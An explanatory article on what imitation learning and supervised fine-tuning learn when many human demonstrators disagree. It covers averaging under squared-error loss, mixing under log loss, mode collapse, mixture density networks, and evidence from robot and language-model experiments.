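# What imitation learns from many inconsistent human demonstrators

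## One model trained to copy many people

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of people doing it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as rules, such as steering a car, fitting a nut on a peg, or answering a request for advice. The recordings usually come from more than one person, so a single program has to learn from people who do the same task differently.

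Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and colleagues ran into the problem in *Learning to Fly* (1992), when they tried to build an autopilot for a flight simulator from logs of people flying it. They recruited 20 volunteers, found that many flights from a few pilots were more useful than a few flights from many, and kept three pilots with 30 flights each. The three still flew too differently for the team to merge their logs. One held altitude with the throttle, since more engine power makes a plane climb. The other two used the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tip the nose up or down. Either method works, but across all 90 flights the same loss of height leads sometimes to more power and sometimes to a pull on the stick, and it's impossible to tell from the instrument readings which will follow. So the team built a separate autopilot for each pilot.

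Developers of language models have mostly trained one model on many people's demonstrations. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to do the writing and labelling, and gathered answers to about 13,000 prompts. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the whole collection rather than building a separate model for each contractor.

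### Policies, losses and temperature

A demonstration is one example of the wanted behaviour, such as a written answer or a recorded robot movement. The person who produces it is called a demonstrator, or an annotator if the work is paid labelling or writing. The pool is all the demonstrators whose work goes into one training set.

Training turns the demonstrations into a policy, a rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability in each situation $s$. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest way to get a policy is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. For a robot arm, the situation might be the positions of the objects and the arm, and the action a list of joint movements. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)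 is behavioural cloning applied to a base model, a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. The prompt is the situation and the written answer is the action.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the policy is from the demonstrations and that training pushes down. Where actions are numbers, such as steering angles, engineers often have the policy output a single action $f_\theta(s)$ and use squared-error loss, the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action, summed over all demonstrations $i$:

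$$L_{\text{sq}}(\theta)=\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2$$

An error twice as large costs four times as much. Written answers have no natural distance of this kind between them, so language models use log loss, also called cross-entropy. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the demonstrator actually did:

$$L_{\log}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

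A demonstrated answer adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if the probability was 0.01, and nothing if it was 1. An answer is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log loss is the sum of its tokens' log losses. This formula is still in regular use. For example, *MUSE* (2026), which fine-tunes Google's Gemma 4 12B to tutor students in programming, writes its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective in this form.

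Neither formula has a term for who produced $a_i$, so a contradiction between two annotators affects the sum exactly as it would if one annotator had contradicted herself.

One more setting comes in after training, when the model produces its outputs by sampling from the policy. Temperature, written $T$, reshapes the probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them so that they again add up to one:

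$$p_T(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two outputs have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, then $T=0.5$ changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, and as $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the likelier output approaches 1. Language models apply temperature to each token rather than to whole answers. A low temperature can hide much of what a model has learned, because a policy that gives substantial probability to two answers will almost always produce the same one when $T$ is near 0.

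### Where the inconsistency comes from

Demonstrators can differ in method. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues had people steer a simulated robot arm to pick up a round nut and put it on a peg. One person moved the arm across the table and then down, while another moved it down first and then across. The paper describes such choices as subconscious, so the people making them would probably not have thought to mention them.

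Demonstrators also differ in skill. RoboMimic, a suite of simulated robot tasks that Gandhi and colleagues drew on, grades its six operators as worse, okay or better. Gandhi and colleagues use "heterogeneity" for distinct but equally good behaviours and "suboptimality" for poor demonstrations, but the two are hard to tell apart in data. On a task with a square nut, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations from one proficient operator succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding more demonstrations from the same operator raised that to 54.3%, while adding demonstrations from a different operator lowered it to 27.3%. These are averages over three training runs, and the runs differed by far less than the gap. The drop does not show whether the second operator was clumsy or just used a different method. That matters because clumsy demonstrations are worth throwing out, while a different good method might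 be worth keeping.

Writing style varies even among annotators who agree on substance. One may answer in two sentences and another in six paragraphs with headings. Fine-tuning transfers style readily, sometimes more readily than ability. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports an experiment that trained student models on demonstrations from different teacher models, using the same prompts each time. Each student's reasoning ended up about as long as its teacher's. Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of all the students. The best student, at 22.8, had a middling teacher. Kimi-K3's student had apparently picked up the long reasoning but little of what made it work.

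Annotators also differ in their values. If a user asks whether to report a colleague who has been padding expense claims, two annotators who agree on every fact and write equally well can still give opposite answers, because one puts loyalty first and the other honesty. More care or training would not necessarily make them agree.

Demonstrations can also be inconsistent when the people do not differ at all. A driver pulls left because she hears an ambulance behind her, but the training log contains camera images and no sound. Another driver, on the same stretch of road with no ambulance, goes right. Both acted sensibly, but their actions contradict each other in the log because it lacks information the drivers had. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a model for long research tasks, describes a case where information was removed deliberately.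 While one model searched the web, a supervisor model monitored it and intervened when the search stalled or an important conclusion needed checking. The team then deleted the supervisor's messages and trained a new model on what remained. The new model therefore has to infer from the search history alone when a check is due. This is a reasonable requirement because the supervisor used only evidence available at that point in the search. The driving case is harder because a model cannot infer the ambulance from the camera images.

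So what counts as the situation is partly the trainer's choice. *MUSE* trains one version of the tutor with a list of candidate solutions to the programming problem in its prompt, and another without the list. Replies that would otherwise look arbitrary may be quite predictable given the list.

Even one person is inconsistent. People tire, improve with practice, change their minds, and do the same thing differently on different days for no reason they could give. Using a single demonstrator, as in the flight simulator work, reduces the inconsistency but doesn't remove it.

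Disagreement between demonstrators is harder to spot in language data than in robot logs, because an SFT set usually holds one answer per prompt. Developers often ensure this when they select the data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes sampling several candidate answers to each chat prompt and keeping the one that a scoring model rated highest. For its long-document questions, the *Sage-A1.5* team sampled three solutions each, discarded the wrong ones and kept at most one. On software repairs, however, the same team kept two solutions to a task when two different coding set-ups had both solved it. With one answer per prompt, no two rows of the data set openly conflict, but answers to similar prompts can still disagree. One annotator tells a nurse to quit and open a bakery, and another tells a teacher to keep her job and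 forget about the café. Because a model is trained to generalise from one prompt to the next, it treats both answers as evidence about much the same question.

### Who supplies demonstrations in 2026

Much of the human work of training models now goes through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that recruit coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some of that money pays for work other than demonstrations. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), Horgan quotes a recruiting email he received for Mercor's network, in which generalists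 "write prompts and reference answers" and also grade what models produce. Demonstrators drawn from a workforce this large and varied will still differ in all the ways described above.

Models write a large share of the rest. The SFT data behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* includes 3.7 million mathematics answers from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.5 million programming solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, and conversations from GLM-5. These teacher models come from different companies and have different habits, but each mostly covers its own subject, so they have fewer chances to contradict one another than ten people answering the same kind of question would. Some of the hardware-related data, however, comes from two teachers.

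Mixing teachers within a subject does not necessarily hurt the student. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares student models fine-tuned on solutions from one to five teachers, with the total number of solutions held equal. All the students then had the same reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for its successes. On unfamiliar problems from a benchmark called OMEGA, every student with several teachers beat the student with one. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the students with several teachers did better at every number of attempts the researchers allowed. They may have done better because they began practice with more ways of attacking a problem. In the square nut task, by contrast, adding a second operator's demonstrations only made the results worse.

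### Ten drivers and ten writers

Two invented cases illustrate the possible outcomes. In the first, ten drivers approach the same obstacle in the middle of a road. Six pass it on the left, recorded as −1, and four pass it on the right, recorded as +1. Zero means driving straight ahead, into the obstacle. Each side is a mode, a distinct cluster of behaviour in the same situation, and behaviour with several modes is called multimodal (elsewhere in AI, the word more often describes systems that handle both text and images).

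In the other case, ten writers answer the same request for advice from someone wondering whether to leave a steady job and start a business. Six write a firm yes and four write a firm no. A real SFT set would spread those ten answers over ten similar requests, but putting them under one prompt makes the split easier to see.

Averaging means producing an output that lies between the demonstrated modes and belongs to none of them. The car steers slightly left of centre, because more drivers went left, and hits the obstacle that all ten avoided. In the advice case, averaging would produce a lukewarm reply that none of the ten writers gave, perhaps that it all depends and the user might try the business at weekends. It is less obvious that a language model would average this way, since there is no halfway point between two opposed letters as there is between two steering positions.

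With mixing, the model produces each mode about as often as the pool does. The car goes left on roughly six approaches in ten and right on the other four, and gets past every time. The advice model tells about six users in ten to go ahead and the other four to stay put. Each reply is one that some writer in the pool would endorse. But unlike a sensible adviser, the model may well give opposite advice to a user who asks twice, with complete confidence both times.

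Under mode collapse, a model produces one mode, or a few, much more often than some reference does. In these two cases the reference is the pool. The car always goes left, which hardly matters until the left side is blocked. Every user who asks for advice gets a yes, although four of the writers said no and their answers were in the training data. A model that always said no would also have collapsed, even though most of the writers said yes. A single reply can't reveal the collapse, because a firm yes is also the most likely output of a model that mixes. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask the question many times and compare the share of each answer with the pool's six yeses and four noes.

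## Averaging: an output that no demonstrator would give

A policy that outputs one action and trains on squared-error loss will steer at the obstacle even if training goes perfectly, because that is where the loss is lowest. The proof is short. Fix one situation $s$, let $a$ be the action of a demonstrator picked at random from the pool, and write $\mu(s)$ for the average of those actions, known as the conditional mean. For any output $f$, adding and subtracting $\mu$ inside the square gives

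$$\lVert f-a\rVert^2=\lVert f-\mu\rVert^2+2(f-\mu)\cdot(\mu-a)+\lVert \mu-a\rVert^2$$

Averaging over the demonstrators makes the middle term vanish, because deviations from a mean cancel out. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f-a\rVert^2\mid s\big]=\lVert f-\mu(s)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2\mid s\big]$$

The last term is the variance of the demonstrators' actions, which the policy can't change. The policy affects only the first term, which falls to zero when $f=\mu(s)$. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for neural networks, assuming unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any function. Robot data sets often fall well short of the first assumption.

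With six drivers at −1 and four at +1, the mean is $0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times 1=-0.2$. The expected loss there is $0.6\times 0.8^2+0.4\times 1.2^2=0.96$.

| What the car does | Expected squared-error loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steers at −0.2 every time | 0.96 | Hits the obstacle |
| Always passes on the left | 1.6 | Gets past |
| Passes left six times in ten, right four times | 1.92 | Gets past |
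| Always passes on the right | 2.4 | Gets past |

The only policy that crashes has the lowest loss, and a policy that copies the drivers in their true proportions has twice that loss. More data doesn't help, because ten thousand drivers with the same split would only make the estimate of −0.2 more precise.

If the loss is the distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions instead of its square, the best single output is the median, which here is −1. The car then always goes left and avoids the obstacle, but it never does what the four drivers who went right did. If the drivers were split five and five, every output from −1 to +1 would have the same loss, including those that steer into the obstacle.

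A policy that outputs probabilities can still have this problem if the distribution has the wrong shape. For continuous actions, the policy is often a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose centre and width come from the network. If the network trains with log loss on the ten drivers, the best centre is again −0.2 and the best variance is 0.96, so the most likely action still steers into the obstacle. If the car crashes whenever it steers within 0.5 of straight ahead, sampling from this Gaussian causes a crash about 38% of the time. Another 13% of samples swerve at least half a unit wider than any driver did.

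Bishop shows that log loss becomes squared-error loss for a Gaussian of fixed width, which explains the resemblance. A network trained this way learns the same output from a bell curve as from two separate humps with the same mean and variance.

### Two positions of the elbow

Bishop's report deals with inverse problems, which run from an effect back to its cause, rather than with disagreement between people. Each cause has one effect, but an effect may have several possible causes. Bishop's first example is a wavy curve, $x=t+0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus a little noise. A network with five hidden units, trained on 1,000 points, learned to predict $x$ from $t$ very well. Bishop then swapped the input and output of the same points. Some values of $x$ now had three correct values of $t$, and a network with 20 hidden units fitted the data badly even after careful tuning, because it traced an average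 of the three.

The second example is a robot arm with two links, one 0.8 units long and the other 0.2. Simple trigonometry gives the position of the arm's tip from the angles of its two joints. A controller has to do the reverse and find the angles that put the tip at a given point. Many points have two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. Both are correct, so this is like having two equally skilled demonstrators with different methods.

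The two solutions bend the elbow by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average is a straight elbow. A network trained on squared-error loss therefore straightened the arm, and the tip overshot to the outer edge of its reach.

Bishop's remedy, the mixture density network, outputs several Gaussians at once, along with a weight for each:

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\,\mu_k(s),\,\sigma_k^2(s)\big)$$

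Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian with centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. The network computes these numbers from the situation and trains on log loss, $-\log p(a\mid s)$. Two narrow Gaussians fit the ten drivers' actions, one at −1 with weight 0.6 and one at +1 with weight 0.4.

Under squared-error loss, every demonstration shifts the same output, which settles at the average of the demonstrated actions. A mixture of Gaussians avoids this because a demonstration shifts each Gaussian in proportion to the probability that this Gaussian produced it. A demonstration in which the driver went left therefore shifts the left Gaussian and has almost no effect on the right one.

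Bishop trained both kinds of network on 1,000 arm positions and tested them on another 1,000. The root-mean-square error in the tip's position was 0.0578 with squared-error loss and 0.0053 with a mixture of two Gaussians, or about 6% and about 0.5% of the arm's full reach of 1.0 units. The mixture's errors stayed small even where both elbow positions were possible.

The number of Gaussians has to be at least the number of modes, which an engineer may not know in advance. Bishop found that a few extra did little harm, since the network can give them almost no weight. The engineer must also decide how the policy chooses an action from the mixture. It can sample or, as Bishop suggests for problems like the arm, take the centre of the Gaussian with the largest weight. Taking the mean of the mixture averages the modes again and can produce an action that no demonstrator would take.

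### When averaging does no harm

Averaging works well when the demonstrations have one mode with noise around it. If all ten drivers pass on the left, some at −0.9 and some at −1.1, the mean of −1 is a good output. It may even be better than any single driver's, because the drivers' individual steering errors cancel out. Bishop's wavy curve in its forward direction also had a single mode with noise, and the plain network fit it very well.

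Averaging two good actions works when the action halfway between them is also good. If demonstrators grip a cup with slightly different force, a grip in between will usually work too, but if some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path leads into the obstacle. Even a mixture density network averages within each mode, which is part of why it works.

### One operator against six

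The standard robot evidence on pooling operators comes from RoboMimic. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on either 200 demonstrations of a task from a single experienced operator or 300 from RoboMimic's six graded operators, who gave 50 each and included two at each skill level. The table gives success rates for policies that received the exact positions of the objects. "Plain" policies used only the current situation, while "memory" policies also used up to ten recent steps.

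| Task | Plain, experienced | Plain, six operators | Memory, experienced | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can to a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The hammer task, called Transport, needs two people working together, so its "experienced" data came from a pair.

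The six-operator policies did worse on the harder tasks despite having more data on at least the can and the nut. These policies output mixtures of five Gaussians, which is Bishop's remedy for averaging, so the worse results did not come from predicting the mean of a squared-error fit. A separate test gives more direct evidence on averaging. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single output, the memory policy's success on six-operator Transport fell from 65.3% to about 27%, a relative drop of 58%. We would expect averaging to cause such a drop, though a mixture might also help for other reasons.

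The comparison between operators can't separate the effect of skill from that of method, and neither can Gandhi and colleagues' test with the square nut. The two inexperienced operators took an average of 357 steps to place the nut, while the two experienced operators in the same set took 185. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to both skill and method but do not say how much each contributes.

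They also split the data by skill. On the nut task, a plain policy trained on the two experienced operators succeeded 58.7% of the time, and adding the two inexperienced operators' demonstrations lowered that to 46.7%. For the memory policy, the same addition raised success from 66.0% to 73.3%. So the extra demonstrations contained something useful, but only the policy with memory benefited from it. Perhaps the last few steps of a movement show which method is under way, so a policy with memory can continue with that method instead of choosing again at each step. The experiment did not test this or rule out simpler explanations, such as memory helping the policy get through the operators' pauses.

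### Does averaging happen in practice?

For several years, roboticists widely assumed that averaging was the main reason to avoid squared-error loss. Many switched to generative policies, which learn a whole distribution of actions and sample from it. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption on 28 robot benchmarks. It compared flow models, which are generative policies that turn random noise into an action over nine small steps, with regression policies, which output one action and are trained with squared-error loss. Both kinds of policy used the same network architectures, whereas earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network.

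Regression did about as well as flow policies on most tasks when both used the same architecture. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, most of which required precision. One was Tool-Hang, where the robot has to fit a hook into a base and hang a wrench on it.

Pan and colleagues then tested directly for separate modes. If a policy has learned to go either left or right, the mean of its samples should lie in between, and carrying it out should ruin performance. So they drew 64 actions from the flow policy and had the robot carry out the mean.

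| Task | One sampled action | Mean of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block to a target) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (complete four household sub-tasks) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Using the mean action barely hurt performance. Plots of the sampled actions also showed one cluster rather than two, even in situations chosen to be ambiguous. In Push-T, with the robot on the T's line of symmetry, every sampled path went to the same side, which looks more like mode collapse than averaging.

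Another experiment removed the inconsistency from the data. The researchers ran a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang with its randomness switched off, then trained new policies on its successful runs. Flow still beat regression, 0.72 to 0.64, so something other than conflicting demonstrations must explain part of its advantage. The paper attributes this to flow policies refining an action in several steps and training with added noise. A simpler two-step policy that isn't designed to learn a distribution performed about as well as flow. But on the original human data, flow had led by 0.78 to 0.58. The gap therefore shrank by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.08, which is more than the "slight" narrowing the paper describes. Human inconsistency may account for a fair share of the gap on this task, although the new data could also have been easier to learn from in other ways.

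Consistent with Bishop's derivation, Pan and colleagues agree that regression averages two behaviours when the data contain both in the same situation, but they argue that these data sets rarely do. A robot's situation is described by many numbers, and a few hundred demonstrations cover so little of that space that two people seldom do different things in nearly the same place. A flexible network can then fit both people's actions by switching sharply from one to the other as the situation changes slightly. In Kitchen, where people did the sub-tasks in different orders, regression policies produced about as wide a variety of orders as flow policies did over 1,000 runs.

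For the ten drivers, this would mean that no two approach at quite the same speed and angle. The network can learn to go left at 41 kilometres an hour and right at 43 without hitting anything. Its choice of side then depends on a detail that didn't matter to the drivers. If thousands more drivers filled in the gaps between those speeds, the network could no longer use speed to separate left from right, and it should start to average the two. That prediction follows from the mathematics, but the 28 benchmarks do not test it.

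The results also don't show what happens when the demonstrators are known to differ. Tool-Hang's human data came from one operator, and none of the three tasks in the mean-action test used RoboMimic's six-operator data. The paper does report success rates on that data, but neither flow nor regression is consistently better, a pattern that averaging alone would not produce. On Transport with exact object positions, the best flow policy reached 0.52 and the best regression policy only 0.28, but with camera images regression was ahead, 0.40 to 0.32. On the square nut task, regression was slightly ahead with exact positions, 0.94 to 0.90, but behind with images, 0.76 to 0.90.

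Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, built a test in which human demonstrations conflict. In their Avoiding task, a robot arm starts from a fixed point and has to cross a table without touching any of six obstacles. The data contain four human demonstrations of each of the 24 successful routes. The better of two single-output policies had an average success rate of 0.833 over six training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.408. Five runs that always succeeded and one that always failed would give these figures. The best generative policy scored 0.950 and varied little between runs.

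So even here, averaging was far from certain to cause a crash. A likely reason is that averaging only matters where the routes split. Once the arm has drifted a little to one side, only some of the routes pass through its position, and the demonstrations there mostly agree. But a single-output policy that got through always took the same one of the 24 routes.

### Do language models average?

Bishop's analysis also covers log loss over tokens, which language models use. Suppose the output is a choice between categories, and each demonstration is a row of zeros with a one in the chosen place. The best output is again the average of the demonstrations, but here the average is a list of probabilities. If six demonstrations choose "yes" and four choose "no", the average is 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. "Maybe" gets zero because nobody chose it. The car would be safe for the same reason if its driver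 chose between three buttons, for left, straight on and right, because no demonstrator would have pressed "straight on".

A language model makes this kind of choice at every token. Suppose half the annotators recommend spending 5 hours a week on a new business and the other half recommend 40. A model that fits their answers well will output 5 or 40. Training doesn't push it toward 22, because log loss doesn't reward a number for being close to the annotators' numbers.

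Log loss therefore does not produce a noncommittal "it depends" by blending a firm yes with a firm no. That answer must have another cause, and the explanations below are conjecture.

The simplest explanation for a hedged answer is that people wrote answers like it. Many annotators hedge when a stranger asks whether to quit a job, and the base model was trained on a great deal of even-handed advice. If three writers in ten hedge, a model that hedges three times in ten is mixing their answers rather than averaging them, even though the hedge falls between the other answers.

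Hedging could also spread from one kind of prompt to another. The training set may contain no answer to an accountant who wants to open a garden centre. It contains a firm yes to a nurse and a firm no to a teacher, and it may contain careful lists of pros and cons in answers about mortgages or moving abroad. If the model treats the accountant's question as another big life decision, it may answer with a list too. This would look like averaging, because no annotator answered that kind of question with a list, but the model would be reusing a form of answer it learned from other kinds of questions.

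A third possibility is splicing. The model writes one token at a time, and if its later tokens depend too weakly on the earlier ones, it may open with a yes and then give reasons for staying put. Each sentence could have come from a demonstrator with a firm view, but the whole answer reads like a compromise. A model that conditions more reliably on its own earlier output should splice less.

Later training may also add hedges if it rewards answers according to people's ratings. Suppose everyone in the pool gives 10 points to a firm answer they agree with, 0 to one they disagree with, and 7 to a hedge. If 60% agree with yes and 40% with no, a firm yes averages 6, a firm no averages 4, and the hedge averages 7. This training averages people's scores rather than their answers, and it can favor a hedge only if one is already among the answers being rated.

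To separate some of these explanations, a researcher could fine-tune a base model only on firm answers, half yes and half no, and count its hedges on new questions before and after. If the hedges came from its pretraining text, they should become rare. If they became more common, the model would be producing compromises from fine-tuning data that contain none, and the comparison with the car would be closer than the mathematics of log loss suggests.

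## Mixing: reproducing the demonstrators in proportion

Log loss does more than rule out answers that nobody gave. A policy that makes it as low as possible produces every answer exactly as often as the pool does. To see why, let $w_i$ be the share of the demonstrations that come from demonstrator $i$, whose own policy is $\pi_i$. The pool's distribution is the weighted sum of these policies:

$$\bar p(a\mid s)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

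In situation $s$, a policy $\pi$ then has an expected log loss of

$$-\sum_a \bar p(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)=-\sum_a \bar p(a\mid s)\log \bar p(a\mid s)+\sum_a \bar p(a\mid s)\log\frac{\bar p(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The first term on the right is the pool's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are. Training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $\pi=\bar p$ and positive otherwise. This is because the logarithm bends downward, so the average of $\log(\pi/\bar p)$ is never more than the log of the average of $\pi/\bar p$. The average of $\pi/\bar p$ is at most 1, so its log is at most zero.

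For the ten writers, six of whom say yes and four no, the loss is lowest at the pool's own split:

| How often the model says yes | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Each writer's weight in the mixture is their share of the demonstrations. Suppose six writers answer "yes" and contribute 100 answers each, while four answer "no" and contribute 300 each. The data then contains 600 yeses and 1,200 noes, so the model outputs "no" two-thirds of the time, even though most of the writers would say "yes".

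### What the result assumes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the equal-weight version of this result to prove that an unmodified mixture can't outperform its best member. They assume unlimited data, a learner that can represent any function, and a demonstrator picked at random for each prompt. The outputs must also be sampled at temperature 1 to match the pool. Real training departs from all of these conditions to some degree.

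Data are always limited. If one writer in 20 holds some view, a random sample of 20 answers will miss it 36% of the time, and a model that fits such a sample exactly will give the view no probability. An SFT set with one answer per prompt is a more extreme case. A flexible model that trains on it for long enough can give each recorded answer a probability near 1, so its answers to those prompts no longer reflect the disagreement among writers. Mixing therefore depends on the model treating similar prompts alike and on training stopping before the model memorises the answers. More data does not fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues train chess models on games from a database of about a billion, and even there, players are extremely unlikely to have covered the same positions after about move 15.

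The model must also be able to represent the mixture. A single Gaussian can't represent a group of drivers in which some go left and others go right. A language model can assign any probabilities to the next token, but it can only reproduce a mixture of whole answers if its predictions properly take into account the tokens it has already written.

Prompts rarely reach annotators at random. Platforms send medical questions to doctors, and annotators who can choose tend to take subjects they like. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, replace the fixed weights with the probability of each demonstrator given the prompt:

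$$\bar p(a\mid s)=\sum_i P(i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Suppose a cautious accountant and an enthusiastic founder each write half of a data set, but the founder writes 80% of the answers about start-ups. On that subject, a model that mixes will give the founder's kind of answer 80% of the time. If each writes more about what they know best, the mixture can outperform either of them.

An experiment by Abreu and colleagues gives some direct evidence of mixing at temperature 1. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of the facts and were wrong about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the experts' paragraphs. Sampled at temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as expected if it repeats their errors about as often as they make them. Developers often sample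 at lower temperatures, which favours the majority answer.

### Staying consistent through a long answer

A model can splice two writers' answers together if it ignores the tokens it has already written. Suppose writer A always writes "aa", writer B always writes "bb", and each supplies half the data. A model that bases its second token on its first will write "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time. If it instead picks both tokens at random, each token still has the right proportions, but half the answers are "ab" or "ba", which neither writer would give. Over ten tokens, this second model sticks to one letter only 2 times in 1,024.

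Log loss penalises that mistake heavily. On a ten-token answer, the model that ignores history has a loss of 6.93, against 0.69 for the one that uses it, because only the first token is really uncertain. Training therefore pushes a model to work out which kind of writer it is continuing. The best next-token probabilities are

$$\pi(x_t\mid s,x_{<t})=\sum_i P(i\mid s,x_{<t})\,\pi_i(x_t\mid s,x_{<t})$$

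where $x_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The weight on each writer now depends on that text as well as on the prompt.

Suppose A writes 60% of the answers and B writes 40%, and a certain opening phrase appears in 90% of A's answers and 30% of B's. Once the phrase has appeared, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.9}{0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.3}=0.82$$

A second, equally distinctive phrase would raise A's probability to 0.93. If the opening phrase is missing, A's probability falls to 0.18. The phrase appears in 66% of answers, so the average of 0.82 and 0.18, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 0.6. The pool's overall split therefore stays the same even though each answer leans further toward one writer.

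The general result comes from game theory. A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomises at each move. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy can be matched by a behavioural strategy that gives each outcome the same probability, provided the player has perfect recall, meaning that they never forget their own moves or anything they have learned. Picking one writer at random and copying that person throughout is a mixed strategy, and choosing each token in turn is a behavioural one. A model that chooses each token based on everything it has written so far can therefore reproduce the pool's answers without ever choosing a writer, though it generally can't if it loses access to the opening.

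Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and sampled new ones. Of these, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third, close to the true proportions. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of its output consisted of that author's statements.

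Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit by hand controlled the tone of the reviews it generated. But models don't always keep an author consistent. In one of Andreas's examples, a version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother made it for them throughout their childhood.

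### When the demonstrator knew something the model does not

Inferring the writer from the text does no harm if the writers differ only in taste. An answer that opens in A's style by chance should continue in A's style. The inference becomes risky when the demonstrators' choices depended on facts missing from the model's input.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of where the prize was beforehand, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model acts for itself, it picks a box at random, so its chance of a prize is one in two. But it predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own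 random choice as evidence of what the expert knew.

Kuhn's theorem doesn't help here, because the model can't follow the expert's plan. That plan, "open the box with the prize", requires telling apart two situations that look identical to the model. The model can copy how often the expert opened each box, but not how the expert's choice depended on where the prize was.

The error comes down to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action, and $o$ what happens next. When the expert acts, the right inference is

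$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

When the model acts without knowing $\theta$, its action reveals nothing about $\theta$, and the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ should go.

Ortega and colleagues show what happens when an imitator treats its own actions as if the expert had chosen them. In their example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. If the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should count against that machine, because a loss is only a third as likely if machine 3 is the best. But the imitator also counts the play as the expert's, and the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Multiplying the two factors gives 2, so each loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that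 it is the best. In two of the three runs of 20 plays shown in the paper, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. In three more runs, an imitator that didn't count its own plays as evidence ended up mostly playing the best one.

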